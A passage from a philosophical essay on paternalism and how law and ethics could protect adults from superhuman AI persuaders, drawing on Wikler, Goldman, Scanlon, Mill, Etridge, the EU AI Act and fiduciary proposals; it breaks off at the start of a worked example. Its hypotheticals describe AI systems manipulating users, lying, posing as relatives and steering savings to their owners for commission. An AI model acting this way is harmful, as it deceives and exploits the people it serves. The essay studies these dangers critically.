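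The comparison with a child supports guardianship less than it seems to. If a salesman talks a ten-year-old out of her savings, people blame the salesman and make him return the money. The girl has guardians because she cannot yet support herself or foresee many ordinary dangers, and she would have them even if no salesman had called. An adult who meets an AI persuader may have neither of these difficulties, and then the persuader would be the only reason to give her a guardian.

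Wikler's argument is stronger in one respect when applied to persuaders rather than cities. Practice and teaching help people fill in tax forms because the forms do not get harder as people learn, but a persuader can adjust to whatever its listeners have learned. Dealing with it may therefore remain beyond them however well schools prepare them.

But the move also takes away the abler majority that Wikler relies on. In his city, most people manage, and they benefit from the arrangements that defeat a few. If no human being can resist a superhuman persuader, there is no such majority whose convenience could justify the difficulty.

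### Whether the standard should rise with the stakes

Bioethicists have long debated a different kind of relative competence. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock hold that the ability a patient needs to decide for himself depends on how much he stands to lose. If a mildly confused man with pneumonia would probably die without a safe antibiotic, he might be competent to accept it but not to refuse it. *Patients' Decision-Making Competence* (Schöne-Seifert 2017), a critical study of the idea, cites sources for it from as early as 1977. Feinberg's sliding scale for voluntary choice works similarly.

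A decision's stakes don't always match its difficulty. Refusing a blood transfusion may be fatal but easy to understand, whereas two phone contracts can be very hard to compare and cost almost the same. Wikler's argument concerns difficulty, and Buchanan and Brock's concerns stakes. A persuader could make decisions harder by hiding what is wrong with an offer, and raise the stakes by steering people towards larger gambles. On the sliding scale, a woman might be competent to take a system's advice about which film to watch but not about what to do with her pension.

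DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, rejects the sliding scale, arguing against Buchanan and Brock and against Feinberg. He describes the demand for greater competence where the risk is greater as paternalistic. That seems right, at least when the person who assesses the risk also sets the standard. A doctor who thinks a patient's refusal of treatment is foolish can raise the standard until she fails, and his finding that she is incompetent then partly reflects his opinion of her choice. Officials could similarly demand exceptional judgement from anyone who had reached an unwelcome political conclusion after talking to a chatbot, by claiming that the conclusion was too dangerous for ordinary minds.

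Higher stakes can justify a more careful check without raising the standard a person must meet. A bank asks for more proof before it sends fifty thousand pounds than before it sends fifty, but both times it is checking whether the customer owns the account. A doctor could likewise look harder for signs of confusion when a mistake would be fatal, and still require only ordinary understanding. If a woman wanted to sign over her house on an AI system's advice, a lawyer could check carefully that she understood what she was signing, without asking whether she could beat the system in an argument.

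This protects her from losing her standing because the decision is large, but it may not protect her from the system. She could fully understand that she was giving away her house and still be doing it because of a lie about her son, and a test of her abilities would not detect the lie.

### Where the argument is weak

Wikler's account of competence needs to allow for the help people can get. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* repeats an estimate that completing a US tax return takes an IQ of around 90, which would put it beyond more than 20% of American adults. The figure is rough, and people who score lower may still manage the task with help from a relative, an accountant or software. Even if the figure is roughly right, nobody infers that a fifth of American adults need guardians. A person should count as incompetent, in any sense that could justify supervision, only if she would be in serious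 danger even with the help available to her. Wikler can accept that amendment, but far fewer people will then fall below his minimum.

The claim that the majority sets the difficulty of life is true only in a loose sense. According to *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?*, advanced societies seem to demand more and more cognitive ability, while the ageing of their populations may be reducing the supply. No majority chose that combination, and a majority would find it very hard to reverse. Whether anyone chose the difficulty of a task matters for deciding if people who find it too hard have a complaint against anyone, but it does not matter for the definition of competence, since the task is equally hard either way.

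Incompetence also justifies less supervision than it appears to. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It argues that limited guardianship can give people with intellectual disabilities more freedom while still giving them the protection they need. For example, a guardian might control a man's investments but let him decide where to live and whom to marry. If supervision always took this form, Wikler's conclusion would be much less alarming. But supervision is harder to limit when it is meant to protect people from persuasion, because what people hear affects nearly all their decisions. A guardian with authority only over what a man reads could still influence how he invests, how he votes and whom he marries.

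The weakest step is the claim that the majority may arrange things as it likes. Wikler defends it by denying that everyone has a "natural, inalienable right to self-determination" that would rule out every arrangement disadvantageous to less talented people. He is surely correct, since such a right might forbid cities, but it doesn't follow that the majority may choose *any* arrangement. A hilly town need not flatten its hills for people in wheelchairs, but it would wrong them if it put six steps in front of its new courthouse when a ramp would have cost about the same. The town has to consider how much each arrangement harms the people it disadvantages and how much an alternative would burden everyone else. If an arrangement would take away people's control over their own lives, the majority needs very good reasons for choosing it.

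AI persuaders are more like the steps than the hills, because they are products whose makers can change their design. Bengio and colleagues say developers can make AI systems less dangerous by confining their knowledge to one field, limiting what they can do or how far ahead they can plan, or having a safer system check their actions. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, would explain events and estimate probabilities, but would not act in the world to imitate or please people. Another safeguard would withhold a prediction if publishing it would influence events in unacceptable ways, such as by swaying an election.

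Scientist AI is a research plan, so it cannot show that a safe system would be as useful as the systems it replaced. Restricting persuasive power may also make a system less helpful, because one that can explain a diagnosis clearly to a frightened patient probably has some of the skills it would need to mislead him. That is a reason to look for designs that keep the clarity and remove the manipulation, but it doesn't justify ignoring the problem. If a company builds a sales system its customers cannot resist and then cites their weakness as a reason to supervise them, it is relying on an incompetence it created.

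This also changes what the example of the city can support. City life is hard for some people, but it brings most of them wages, hospitals and company. An irresistible sales pitch brings the public very little. Even a majority that could resist it would struggle to justify allowing it if that meant restricting other people's liberty.

### If the persuaders cannot be kept out

If design rules failed because anyone could run a persuasive system at home, or because operators abroad ignored the rules, people would face these systems as Wikler's farmhand faces the city, except that they could not go back to the farm. The complaint that someone should have built the systems differently might still be just, but it would not protect anyone. Wikler's argument would then regain much of its strength. If adults were in danger of serious harm and no help short of supervision was enough, the fact that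 their own faculties had not changed would be a poor reason not to supervise them.

Even then, the argument supports supervising people only in matters where the danger arises. A woman who cannot safely judge a message from a stranger may still judge well what her sister tells her, though this limit is harder to defend if her sister has been talking to the same system.

A guardian would also have to be more capable than the person he protects. Wikler's enhanced majority is, because its members can do tasks that everyone else cannot. If AI systems out-argue every human being, a human guardian who reads a system's messages to decide which ones his ward may see is in as much danger as she is. He would be safer if he blocked all such messages unread, but that takes no special judgement, and an adult who understood the danger could ask for the same block herself. A guardian able to weigh the messages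 would probably have to be another AI system, and somebody would have to decide whether to believe it.

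## The view that adults can be protected without being treated as minors

The law already protects competent adults from influence without treating them as children. A judge keeps some evidence from a jury, and a court can cancel a patient's large gift to her doctor. Neither has to find the jurors or the patient immature. If similar protections could protect people from superhuman persuaders, it would matter much less whether maturity is a fixed minimum or depends on one's surroundings.

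The judge controls what the jurors hear because anyone might give certain evidence too much weight, which makes this a case of epistemic paternalism. The court cancels the gift because of the trust between patient and doctor, and it would not have intervened if the patient had given the same sum to a stranger.

### Keeping evidence from a jury

Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, introduced the idea of epistemic paternalism in a 1991 article about the control of communication. He discusses a plausible rule about sharing evidence, which *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) quotes. Under this rule, if one person has to make up her mind about a question and another controls the evidence that reaches her, he should, from a purely epistemic point of view, give her all the relevant evidence he can supply with negligible effort or expense. Judges break this rule when they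 keep hearsay, past crimes and testimony about the defendant's character from jurors without asking them first.

Goldman defends excluding such evidence by arguing that jurors are more likely to reach the truth without it. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the US Supreme Court explained that courts exclude character evidence, though it is relevant, for fear that it will "overpersuade" the jury.

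Withholding evidence from jurors makes them more accurate only if they would overrate it so badly that they would be further from the right answer with it than without it. Suppose the other evidence makes it 50% likely that a man committed a burglary, and his two earlier burglaries should double the odds, which gives 67%. If jurors who hear about his record become 90% sure, they are 23 points too high. Jurors who never hear about it stay at 50%, which is 17 points too low, so withholding the record brings them closer to the right answer. But if the record would have raised them only to 80%, they would have been 13 points too high, and hearing it would have been better.

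The same test applies to an AI system's arguments. A system that exaggerates the case for a new medicine may still leave its users better informed than people who have heard nothing about it.

Goldman did not think his example justified controlling information in general. According to Bernal and Axtell's *Epistemic Paternalism* (2020), he accepted that it matters who controls the information, how much power they have, how far their control extends, and what rights citizens have. Bernal and Axtell also point out that jurors and scientists in blinded experiments accept a role in which others will withhold information from them. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration has not accepted such a role.

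The example has another weakness as a model for AI. Excluding evidence mainly protects the defendant, who may go to prison if the jurors are wrong, rather than the jurors themselves. A judge can therefore justify it as preventing harm to someone else, which Mill's liberty principle allows. The courtroom also has safeguards that an AI filter might lack. Both sides' lawyers know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it, and a higher court can overrule the judge.

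### Error that everyone is prone to

In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that it is sometimes right to interfere with people's inquiries without consulting them. He starts from the finding that people are prone to cognitive bias and also overestimate how well they reason. Each of us may therefore see why other people should take advice and use reasoning aids, but not why we should. If help is voluntary, the people who need it most may not take it.

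This ground for protection applies even to experts, because it doesn't depend on immaturity. In *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority*, Croce gives the example of a health department that requires clinicians to use prediction models for diagnosis, to prevent them from overestimating their own abilities. Few people would say that this requirement treats the clinicians as children.

In *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism*, a chapter of the same book, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) says that a defender of such interference must show that it is sometimes permissible in principle and also say when it is justified. He sets two conditions. The alignment condition requires the epistemic reasons for interfering to agree with the other reasons that bear on the case, such as moral ones. A government that read everyone's private messages to correct their mistakes would fail this condition, even if people's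 beliefs improved. The burden-of-proof condition requires the available evidence to make it highly likely that the interference will leave everyone subject to it epistemically better off than the relevant alternatives would.

The word "everyone" makes the second condition demanding. A chatbot might mislead nine users in ten about vaccines but tell the tenth, who has a rare allergy, something true that her doctor missed. Blocking it would improve most people's beliefs but make hers worse, so the block would fail the condition. A label disclosing that a company paid for a recommendation is much more likely to pass, since it is hard to see whose beliefs it would damage.

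Ahlstrom-Vij's premises also apply to whoever does the interfering. If people overestimate their own reasoning, officials who design a filter will probably overestimate theirs. His burden-of-proof condition partly meets this worry, because officials must justify interference with evidence, however confident they are. But someone still has to assess that evidence. Goldman answers that experts are the people entitled to interfere, which Croce disputes. The question of who is entitled is even harder if the danger is a system that can out-argue experts.

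In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks why it matters that people's beliefs improve. If it matters because true beliefs make their lives go better, she argues, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and faces the usual objections. If true beliefs are valuable in themselves, she doubts that this value is great enough to justify interfering with anyone. The second half of her dilemma seems right for trivial beliefs, since few people would want the state to stop a chatbot from misleading them about the height of a mountain. If the false belief concerns a cancer treatment, the first half applies, and a defender of epistemic paternalism may as well admit that the aim is to protect the patient's health.

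### Scanlon's principle and why he gave it up

The best-known objection to controlling speech in order to prevent false beliefs comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) he proposed what he called the Millian principle. As lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain, it is about which justifications for restricting speech are legitimate, rather than which acts of speech are protected. It excludes two kinds of harm from any justification for a legal restriction:

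1. the harm that people suffer in coming to have false beliefs as a result of what someone expressed;
2. the harmful results of what people then do, if the expression contributed only by leading them to believe that those acts were worth doing.

Under this principle, a city can still ban loudspeakers at night, because lost sleep is neither kind of harm, but it cannot ban a pamphlet on the grounds that readers would believe it and be worse off. Scanlon based the principle on the autonomy of listeners, which he thought requires them to see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe. The principle would therefore cover messages written by an AI system, even if the system has no right to speak, because a state that restricted them would still be deciding what adults may be led to believe.

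Scanlon later abandoned the principle. In *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011), he agrees with the philosopher Seana Shiffrin that it is too restrictive, because it would undermine legitimate reasons for laws against false advertising, which exist to stop people from forming false beliefs about what they are buying. He says it was a mistake to base a limit on how speech laws can be justified on a general idea of autonomy. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, however, he still considers theories based on autonomy superior to their main rival, theories based on democracy.

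His later account starts from the reasons people have, as speakers, audiences and bystanders, to want themselves or others to have access to means of expression. The weight of these reasons varies by subject. The account also depends on how governments would probably use a power to regulate. On this view, a rule against false claims by an AI system that sells insurance would be fairly easy to defend. A similar rule for political argument would be much harder to defend, because people have strong reasons to want political argument and governments have strong reasons to misuse power over it.

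In a 1979 article, Scanlon described the main interest of audiences as having a good environment in which to form their beliefs and desires. Bernal and Axtell report that Ahlstrom-Vij answers the objection from autonomy by saying that epistemically paternalistic practices aim to provide such an environment. Scanlon is therefore closer to the paternalists he was supposed to refute. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a particular authority would use its power to provide that environment.

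Scanlon keeps one general prohibition, that governments must not interfere with the development and operation of people's minds. He thinks people have a strong reason to object to any such interference, and that this objection, unlike his account of free speech, does not vary with the subject. The objection would count heavily against a state that ran its own superhuman persuader to talk citizens out of beliefs that a commercial one had given them.

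### Mill's argument about the censor

Mill objects to suppressing false opinions because whoever does it assumes that he cannot be wrong. By this he means that the censor decides the question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not that the censor feels certain.

Mill's chief example is Marcus Aurelius, a Roman emperor whom he thought wiser and better than almost anyone of his time, and who persecuted the Christians. In an essay on The Victorian Web, C. L. Ten concludes that ordinary people are even more likely to make such mistakes. Ten also reports Mill's answer to Samuel Johnson's comforting idea that truth always survives persecution. Mill called this "idle sentimentality" and said history is full of truths that persecution has put down.

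One reply is that governments have to act on fallible beliefs all the time, such as when they levy taxes or go to war. Mill himself answers that relying on an opinion because nobody has managed to refute it is different from treating it as true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. He thinks we are entitled to rely on our opinions only because others remain free to contradict them. That seems a good answer to anyone who would stop AI systems from defending a particular view of immigration or a particular religion.

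Mill's objection that someone has to decide which claims are false is less effective against rules about method. A judge can exclude hearsay without having an opinion about whether the defendant is guilty. A legislature could likewise forbid AI systems to pose as human beings, hide who is paying them or invent quotations, and anybody could still use an honest system to defend any opinion. But the objection would apply again to a rule against false claims, and even to an instruction to argue only from true claims, which researchers have tried on an AI system.

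A second reply depends on how widely the restriction applies. Macleod notes in *Truth discussion and free speech in On Liberty II* that Mill sometimes treats freedom of discussion as a necessary condition for knowledge. If knowledge required every discussion to be unrestricted, juries could never know that anyone was guilty, so that requirement seems too strong. A more plausible requirement is that society as a whole leave the question open. Jurors go without some evidence for a few weeks, but newspapers may print it after the verdict, and law professors may argue that the rule excluding it is foolish. By contrast, if a filter covered everything a whole population heard from AI systems, few people would be able to notice its mistakes.

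### Undue influence

English courts also protect adults in a different way, based on the relationship between two people rather than on how well either of them reasons. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a transaction that someone entered because another person had unfairly exploited influence over her. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2001. It combined several disputes in which, typically, a wife had put up her home as security for the debts of her husband or his business, the debts had gone unpaid, and the bank wanted the house. The wives argued that their husbands had improperly influenced them.

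Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment, set out how a court should reason when there is no direct evidence of threats or pressure:

1. The person who wants to cancel the transaction has to prove that there was undue influence.
2. She can begin by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, for instance in managing her money. For a few relationships the law presumes influence and does not let anyone disprove it. These include parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, but not husband and wife.
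3. She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship do not readily account for it. A small birthday present to a doctor would not qualify, but half of a patient's savings would.
4. If she shows both, the court may infer that the influence was undue unless the other person produces evidence against it. The burden of producing evidence has then shifted to him.
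5. He may try to show that she acted freely, for example because she had independent advice. If he fails, she can have the transaction set aside.

The third step is necessary because people who trust each other exchange gifts all the time. Lord Nicholls said that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for such an explanation, since the family often lives off the business.

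The court looks at the relationship and the gift, and can ask for an explanation on that basis. It never asks whether the woman is competent, and she may be a surgeon or run a company. Lord Nicholls also recognised that independent advice doesn't settle the matter, because a person may fully understand what she is doing and still be acting under another's undue influence. No test of competence would protect the woman who knowingly gives away her house because of a lie about her son, but this approach helps her.

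*Etridge* also requires the bank to take reasonable steps to make sure that a guarantor understands the risk whenever she is the debtor's wife or has some other non-commercial relationship with the debtor. In practice, a solicitor meets the wife without her husband, explains the documents in plain language and tells her that she has a choice. The solicitor then confirms to the bank that he has done so. Except in glaring cases, he cannot veto her decision to go ahead.

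A similar rule for AI would be easy to describe. Suppose a man has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year, relies on its advice about money, and then transfers most of his pension to a fund the chatbot's owner controls. The company would have to explain itself because of his trust and the transfer together. If it could not, he would get his money back, and no one would have to classify him as vulnerable or take away his account. English courts have not settled whether influence through a chatbot counts, but extending the doctrine to it would not require a new view of adulthood.

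The doctrine has limits, however. It works after the event, for people who have noticed that something went wrong and can afford to sue. It also needs a transaction to cancel, such as the transfer of a pension, so it cannot undo a vote or restore a friendship that someone ended on a chatbot's advice. And the usual remedy, a talk with an independent human adviser, works only if an hour with a solicitor can free someone from the influence, which is less likely if the system is more persuasive than the solicitor and can talk to its user again that night.

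### Protecting everyone or only the vulnerable

European Union law includes some protections for all adults and others for particular groups. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI, has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, whether or not they are young, ill or gullible. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

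Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The rule still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative or deceptive technique. A system that offered ruinous loans to people in extreme poverty might break this rule even if its messages were entirely accurate. Offering the same loans to financially comfortable adults would probably not break either rule.

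The two provisions show that a legislature can give some adults extra protection without taking any decision away from them, since both bind only the companies that supply and use the systems. The general rule would not cover a superhuman persuader that used sound arguments and hid nothing, because it would not be using a manipulative technique. The Act's recitals add that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The rule also requires significant harm, which excludes much else, such as a system that deceives millions of people into each buying a slightly worse phone.

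Some scholars of consumer law think that the distinction between ordinary and vulnerable adults no longer makes sense online. EU rules on unfair commercial practices have long measured a practice against an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, with special treatment for groups made vulnerable by infirmity, age or credulity. Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax and colleagues argue in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022) that digital vulnerability is universal. A company that records what millions of people click on can learn when each of them is tired, short of money or easily tempted, and change what they see accordingly. It also designs the online shop where they make their choices. On this view, the company's position makes people vulnerable, even those with expertise, such as economics professors.

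Wikler's argument about the abler majority also starts from surroundings that a person cannot cope with. He infers that others may supervise her, whereas Helberger and her colleagues infer that the law should restrict whoever built the surroundings. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, has called for companies to bear more of the burden of proof in such cases, which would bring consumer law closer to the doctrine of undue influence.

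One objection is that if everyone counts as vulnerable, regulators cannot use the category to decide whom to help first. A man with dementia is in more danger from a manipulative shop than a professor is, and regulators may overlook him if the law calls them both vulnerable. This is a good reason to keep special rules such as Article 5(1)(b), but they can exist alongside a general one. Officials who get used to calling all adults vulnerable might also start to treat them as incapable. The theory does not support that inference, but politicians may still draw it.

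EU courts have moved slightly toward the scholars' view. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice kept the average consumer standard but accepted that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair that consumer's decisions.

The main chance of going further is the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission has planned since its 2024 review of consumer rules. It would deal with manipulative interface design, addictive features and personalised selling that exploits people's weaknesses. The Commission's public consultation closed in October 2025, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so universal vulnerability is still an argument for changing the law, and consumers cannot yet rely on it as a rule.

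### Whether limiting a speaker is paternalism at all

All these European rules restrict companies, but a law that restricts companies can still be paternalistic, as Gerald Dworkin explained in *Paternalism* (1971). In pure paternalism, the law limits the liberty of the same people it protects, as when it makes car passengers wear seat belts. In impure paternalism, it also limits other people. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, limits manufacturers in order to protect smokers. A defender of the European rules might point out that Mill never objected to restricting one person to prevent harm to another, but that doesn't by itself show that the rules aren't paternalistic.

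The manufacturer does harm other people, but Dworkin still counts the ban as paternalistic because smokers could avoid the harm if they chose. He contrasts it with a ban on polluting the air, which people cannot avoid breathing. Smokers must actively cooperate in their own harm, and a manufacturer whom the law stops can fairly answer that no one is complaining about him. Dworkin suggests that impure paternalism may need an especially strong justification, since the manufacturers lose some of their liberty and cannot even be told that the loss is for their own good.

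Whether a limit on AI persuasion is paternalistic therefore depends on whether the listeners have consented. If a system poses as a woman's nephew and persuades her to hand over her savings, she has not meaningfully consented, so stopping the fraud is ordinary harm prevention.

The same is true if listeners have said they do not want to hear from the system. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail. The Chief Justice wrote that "no one has a right to press even 'good' ideas on an unwilling recipient". The householder made each decision, and the government only enforced it. A register of people who refuse to receive persuasive messages from AI systems would work the same way. It would not be paternalistic even if the messages were true and would have done those people good.

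A willing listener is more like the smoker. Suppose a man knows how persuasive a system is and that its owner wants to change his politics, but wants to talk to it anyway out of curiosity. A law that prevents the conversation for his own good is paternalistic, even though it punishes only the owner.

The difficult case is a person who is willing only because the system has made her so. Someone might start talking to a chatbot about recipes, come to depend on it over several months, and then insist that she wants no protection from it. Her consent seems doubtful, but officials could say the same about anyone whose opinion they disliked. A rule could avoid judging individual minds by having each person choose, before her first conversation, whether the system may try to change her views. If she later wanted to loosen that choice, she would have to wait. Other people and other systems could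 still influence her first choice, but the rule would rely on her own decision, made when there was least reason to doubt it.

The audience for political persuasion by AI usually includes both people who object to it and people who want it. A ban would prevent harm to those who object, but depriving the others would be impure paternalism. A ban is therefore harder to justify if an opt-out would protect the objectors almost as well.

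### How far different protections intrude

Some forms of paternalistic protection are worse than others, and Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, offers a way to rank them. He holds that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes her own judgement for someone else's, believing it superior, and so denies that person equal standing as a rational agent. He thinks this objection is strong but not absolute, and that its strength depends on which of three rational powers the paternalist interferes with.

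The power of recognition is the ability to see something as an option with at least some attraction. Discrimination is the ability to weigh such options and choose among them. Satisfaction is the ability to carry out what one has chosen. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who does not want her adult child to drink. She could try to keep him ignorant of alcohol by changing the channel during advertisements and driving away friends who drink, which interferes with recognition. She could exaggerate the dangers of drinking, which interferes with discrimination. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide that a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him out, which interferes only with satisfaction.

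All three involve deception, so that wrong is roughly constant across them. Cholbi argues that interference with recognition is the worst, because it determines what the son can go on to weigh and pursue, and because it shows the deepest mistrust of his judgement. Interference with satisfaction is the mildest, since the son has already set the goal himself. The ranking only compares ways of interfering with the same goal, so stopping someone from attending the church of her choice may well be worse than hiding a brand of pasta from her. Cholbi concludes that a paternalist should interfere with the least fundamental power she can while still achieving her purpose.

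The ranking distinguishes between measures that people might all call protection from AI. A filter that removed every mention of a risky investment would interfere with recognition, and an official warning that overstated the risk would interfere with discrimination. If a man has told his bank that he never wants to give away his savings on impulse, a two-day delay on large transfers helps him do what he has already chosen. He has also asked for the delay, and in Cholbi's view even minimally rational consent removes the charge of paternalism.

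An accurate warning usually isn't paternalistic either, because it gives a person reasons and lets her respond to them. Cholbi adds, following the philosopher George Tsai, that the way someone offers reasons can still show disrespect. Overwhelming a person with relevant considerations while pressing her to decide quickly leaves her little chance to think. Some persuasive chatbots do this, and so would a safety feature that interrupted every conversation with ten warnings. Cholbi also counts withholding information for someone's benefit as paternalism, even though it leaves her reasoning undisturbed, so a filter that works silently can still be paternalistic.

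Cholbi's account also challenges Ahlstrom-Vij's justification for interfering, which appeals to errors that everyone makes. Cholbi replies to arguments of this kind that any power of reasoning can go wrong, so respecting people's reasoning has to include respecting it when it goes wrong. He supports this with Carter's idea of opacity respect. If he is right, widespread bias alone does not permit interference, and a defender of epistemic paternalism has to show that the benefit is large.

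A legislator might answer that she doesn't think herself superior to anyone, because the rule she proposes will bind her too. That would remove one part of the wrong as Cholbi describes it, since he thinks a paternalist must believe her judgement is better than her target's on the matter at hand. The answer is convincing if most people want the rule, as when friends agree to leave their phones at the door. It is less convincing if many object, because she is then preferring her judgement to theirs, even if she is as easy to fool as they are.

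A ban on a persuasive system can also affect people in different ways. A woman who already knows the information the system provides, and wants help carrying out a plan, loses a tool. Someone else might have learned from the system about a treatment or political cause that nobody had mentioned to him. Under the ban, he loses the chance to consider it and may never find out that he has lost anything.

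## The view that people will need guardians

Rules for companies fail where nobody can enforce them, and a court that cancels a transfer acts after the money has gone. Someone who expects superhuman persuaders to become common may conclude that people need help from someone who can judge what they cannot, while the persuasion is still going on.

### The case for a guardian

People already depend on others who know more and have a duty to act for them, and they don't feel degraded by it. A patient cannot check her surgeon's reading of a scan, and the beneficiary of a trust may know nothing about bonds. A woman who talks to a system that can make any investment sound sensible is worse off than the patient, because the system may serve someone else's interests. If she cannot tell its good arguments from its bad ones, her agreement is poor evidence that the investment suits her.

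Bengio and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people could learn to resist a superhuman persuader as they learn to recognise a doorstep salesman's tricks. People have some defences against manipulation by other people, but a superintelligent system might find strategies quite unlike the ones they are prepared for, as Go programs beat the best players with moves that no player had foreseen. This is a conjecture about future systems, but if it is right, people would learn to recognise the strategies too late to resist them.

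Voluntary help may also miss the people who need it most, as Ahlstrom-Vij warned, because someone who thinks she has found a good investment sees no reason to ask for help. On this view, the guardian has to be in place beforehand and may have to act against her wishes.

That last step is the controversial one, because people could need something like a doctor or a trustee without needing something like a parent. Doctors and trustees do not have the powers of parents. A child cannot choose or dismiss her parents, but a patient can ignore her doctor's advice or find another doctor. The beneficiary of a trust often cannot remove the trustee, but the trustee controls only the money in the trust, which usually came from someone else.

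### Legal models

The law has several ways to help an adult who cannot manage alone. Under full guardianship, a court finds that she lacks capacity and appoints someone to decide about her money, home and medical care. In many places she also loses the power to make contracts or marry. Limited guardianship transfers only the decisions the court lists, such as the sale of a house.

*Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, which favours the limited form, also criticises a proposal to rely on special formal advocates and argues that parents, professionals and legal advocates should share the decisions. Guardianship against AI persuasion could share decisions in a similar way, so that no single company or agency decided what people may hear.

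In supported decision-making, the person being helped keeps the right to decide. Under a 2015 Texas law, for example, an adult with a disability can sign an agreement that names a supporter. The supporter may collect information, explain the options and communicate the adult's decision, but may not make the decision. The adult can end the agreement.

Lawyers disagree about whether the other two models should exist. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and exercise them, for instance by signing a lease. States must also give disabled people access to the support they need to exercise this capacity.

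In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must abolish guardianship and any other arrangement in which someone else decides for a person, however poor her mental abilities. The committee said that if nobody can find out what she wants despite significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their own view of her best interests. Several governments disagree. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood the text to allow substitute decisions as a last resort, with safeguards. Some psychiatrists object that a man who refuses food because he believes it is poisoned may be expressing his illness rather than his will.

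The convention does not cover adults whose only difficulty is a persuasive machine, but the dispute is still relevant to them. If the committee is right that even severe impairment never justifies taking away legal capacity, losing arguments to a machine can hardly justify it. If the critics are right, making decisions for someone is still a last resort, and anyone who wants guardians for ordinary adults must first show that support fails.

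Support may well fail in one respect, because a supporter is supposed to follow the person's will and preferences, which a persuader tries to change. If a system has made a man want to give away his house, a supporter who faithfully helps him do it brings about the result the system was aiming for.

### Advisers with a duty of loyalty

Several scholars want AI systems, or the companies behind them, to have the obligations of a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a doctor. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) defines a fiduciary as a trusted agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person who employs it.

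The law professor Jack Balkin applied the idea to the internet. On his blog, Balkinization (2014), he pointed out that lawyers, doctors and accountants must use what they know about a client to the client's advantage, and called them information fiduciaries. Balkin (2015) developed this into a way to protect privacy and prevent overreaching by online businesses without violating the First Amendment. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, writes that the companies would owe their users loyalty, confidentiality and care. Khan and Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that this can work, partly because the companies' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders.

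Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, apply the idea to assistants. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose the rest, and put the user's interests first. They argue that such a system could be more loyal than a doctor because it has no salary or pride to protect. It could also guard its user against phishing and legal but exploitative scams.

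Loyalty could mean serving the user's wishes or serving her interests, and the difference matters a great deal. Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have the system learn her values from her own choices. Benthall and Shekman want it to align with an assessment of her best interests, and they cite the prudent investor rule as an example of how the law makes best interests precise. The rule holds a trustee to the standards of modern portfolio theory, which include spreading risk, regardless of his or the beneficiary's hunches. An assistant that served a user's wishes might help her put all her money into one company, while one that served her interests would object. This is much the same disagreement as the one over Article 12.

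Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains why a developer might owe these duties even if its terms of service deny it. The developer designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned, which invites the user to rely on it, and the developer keeps the power to change the system afterwards. In Lange's view, this amounts to an undertaking to act for the user, which brings duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. For example, a company that trained a companion system to maximise the time people spend with it could be disloyal even to users who enjoyed that time.

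These duties fall on the adviser, so they give nobody authority over the user. They also have gaps. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues for an overarching duty of loyalty but warns that the common law's version would be hard to adapt to AI agents. Lange says his account does not necessarily cover open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. A duty on the user's own assistant also does not restrain a hostile system that someone else directs at the user.

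A different proposal uses AI to watch AI. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), Etzioni and Etzioni called for "AI Guardians", which would oversee machines rather than people. A monitor in a self-driving car, for instance, might stop it from learning to speed by copying other drivers. They think AI has to do much of this work because no human can follow a system's changes in real time. One type, the ethics bot, would infer a person's moral preferences from her behaviour and guide her other systems accordingly. It would follow her values rather than the manufacturer's or the government's. Humans would keep an off switch for all of these systems.

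### What a guardian could do about one transfer

Suppose a retired teacher has £80,000 in a cheap index fund. Over three weeks an AI system persuades her to move £60,000 of it into a bond issued by a single property company. She has read the terms and understands that she could lose the money. She does not know that the property company pays the system's owner a commission. Possible guardians differ in how much power they would have over this transfer.

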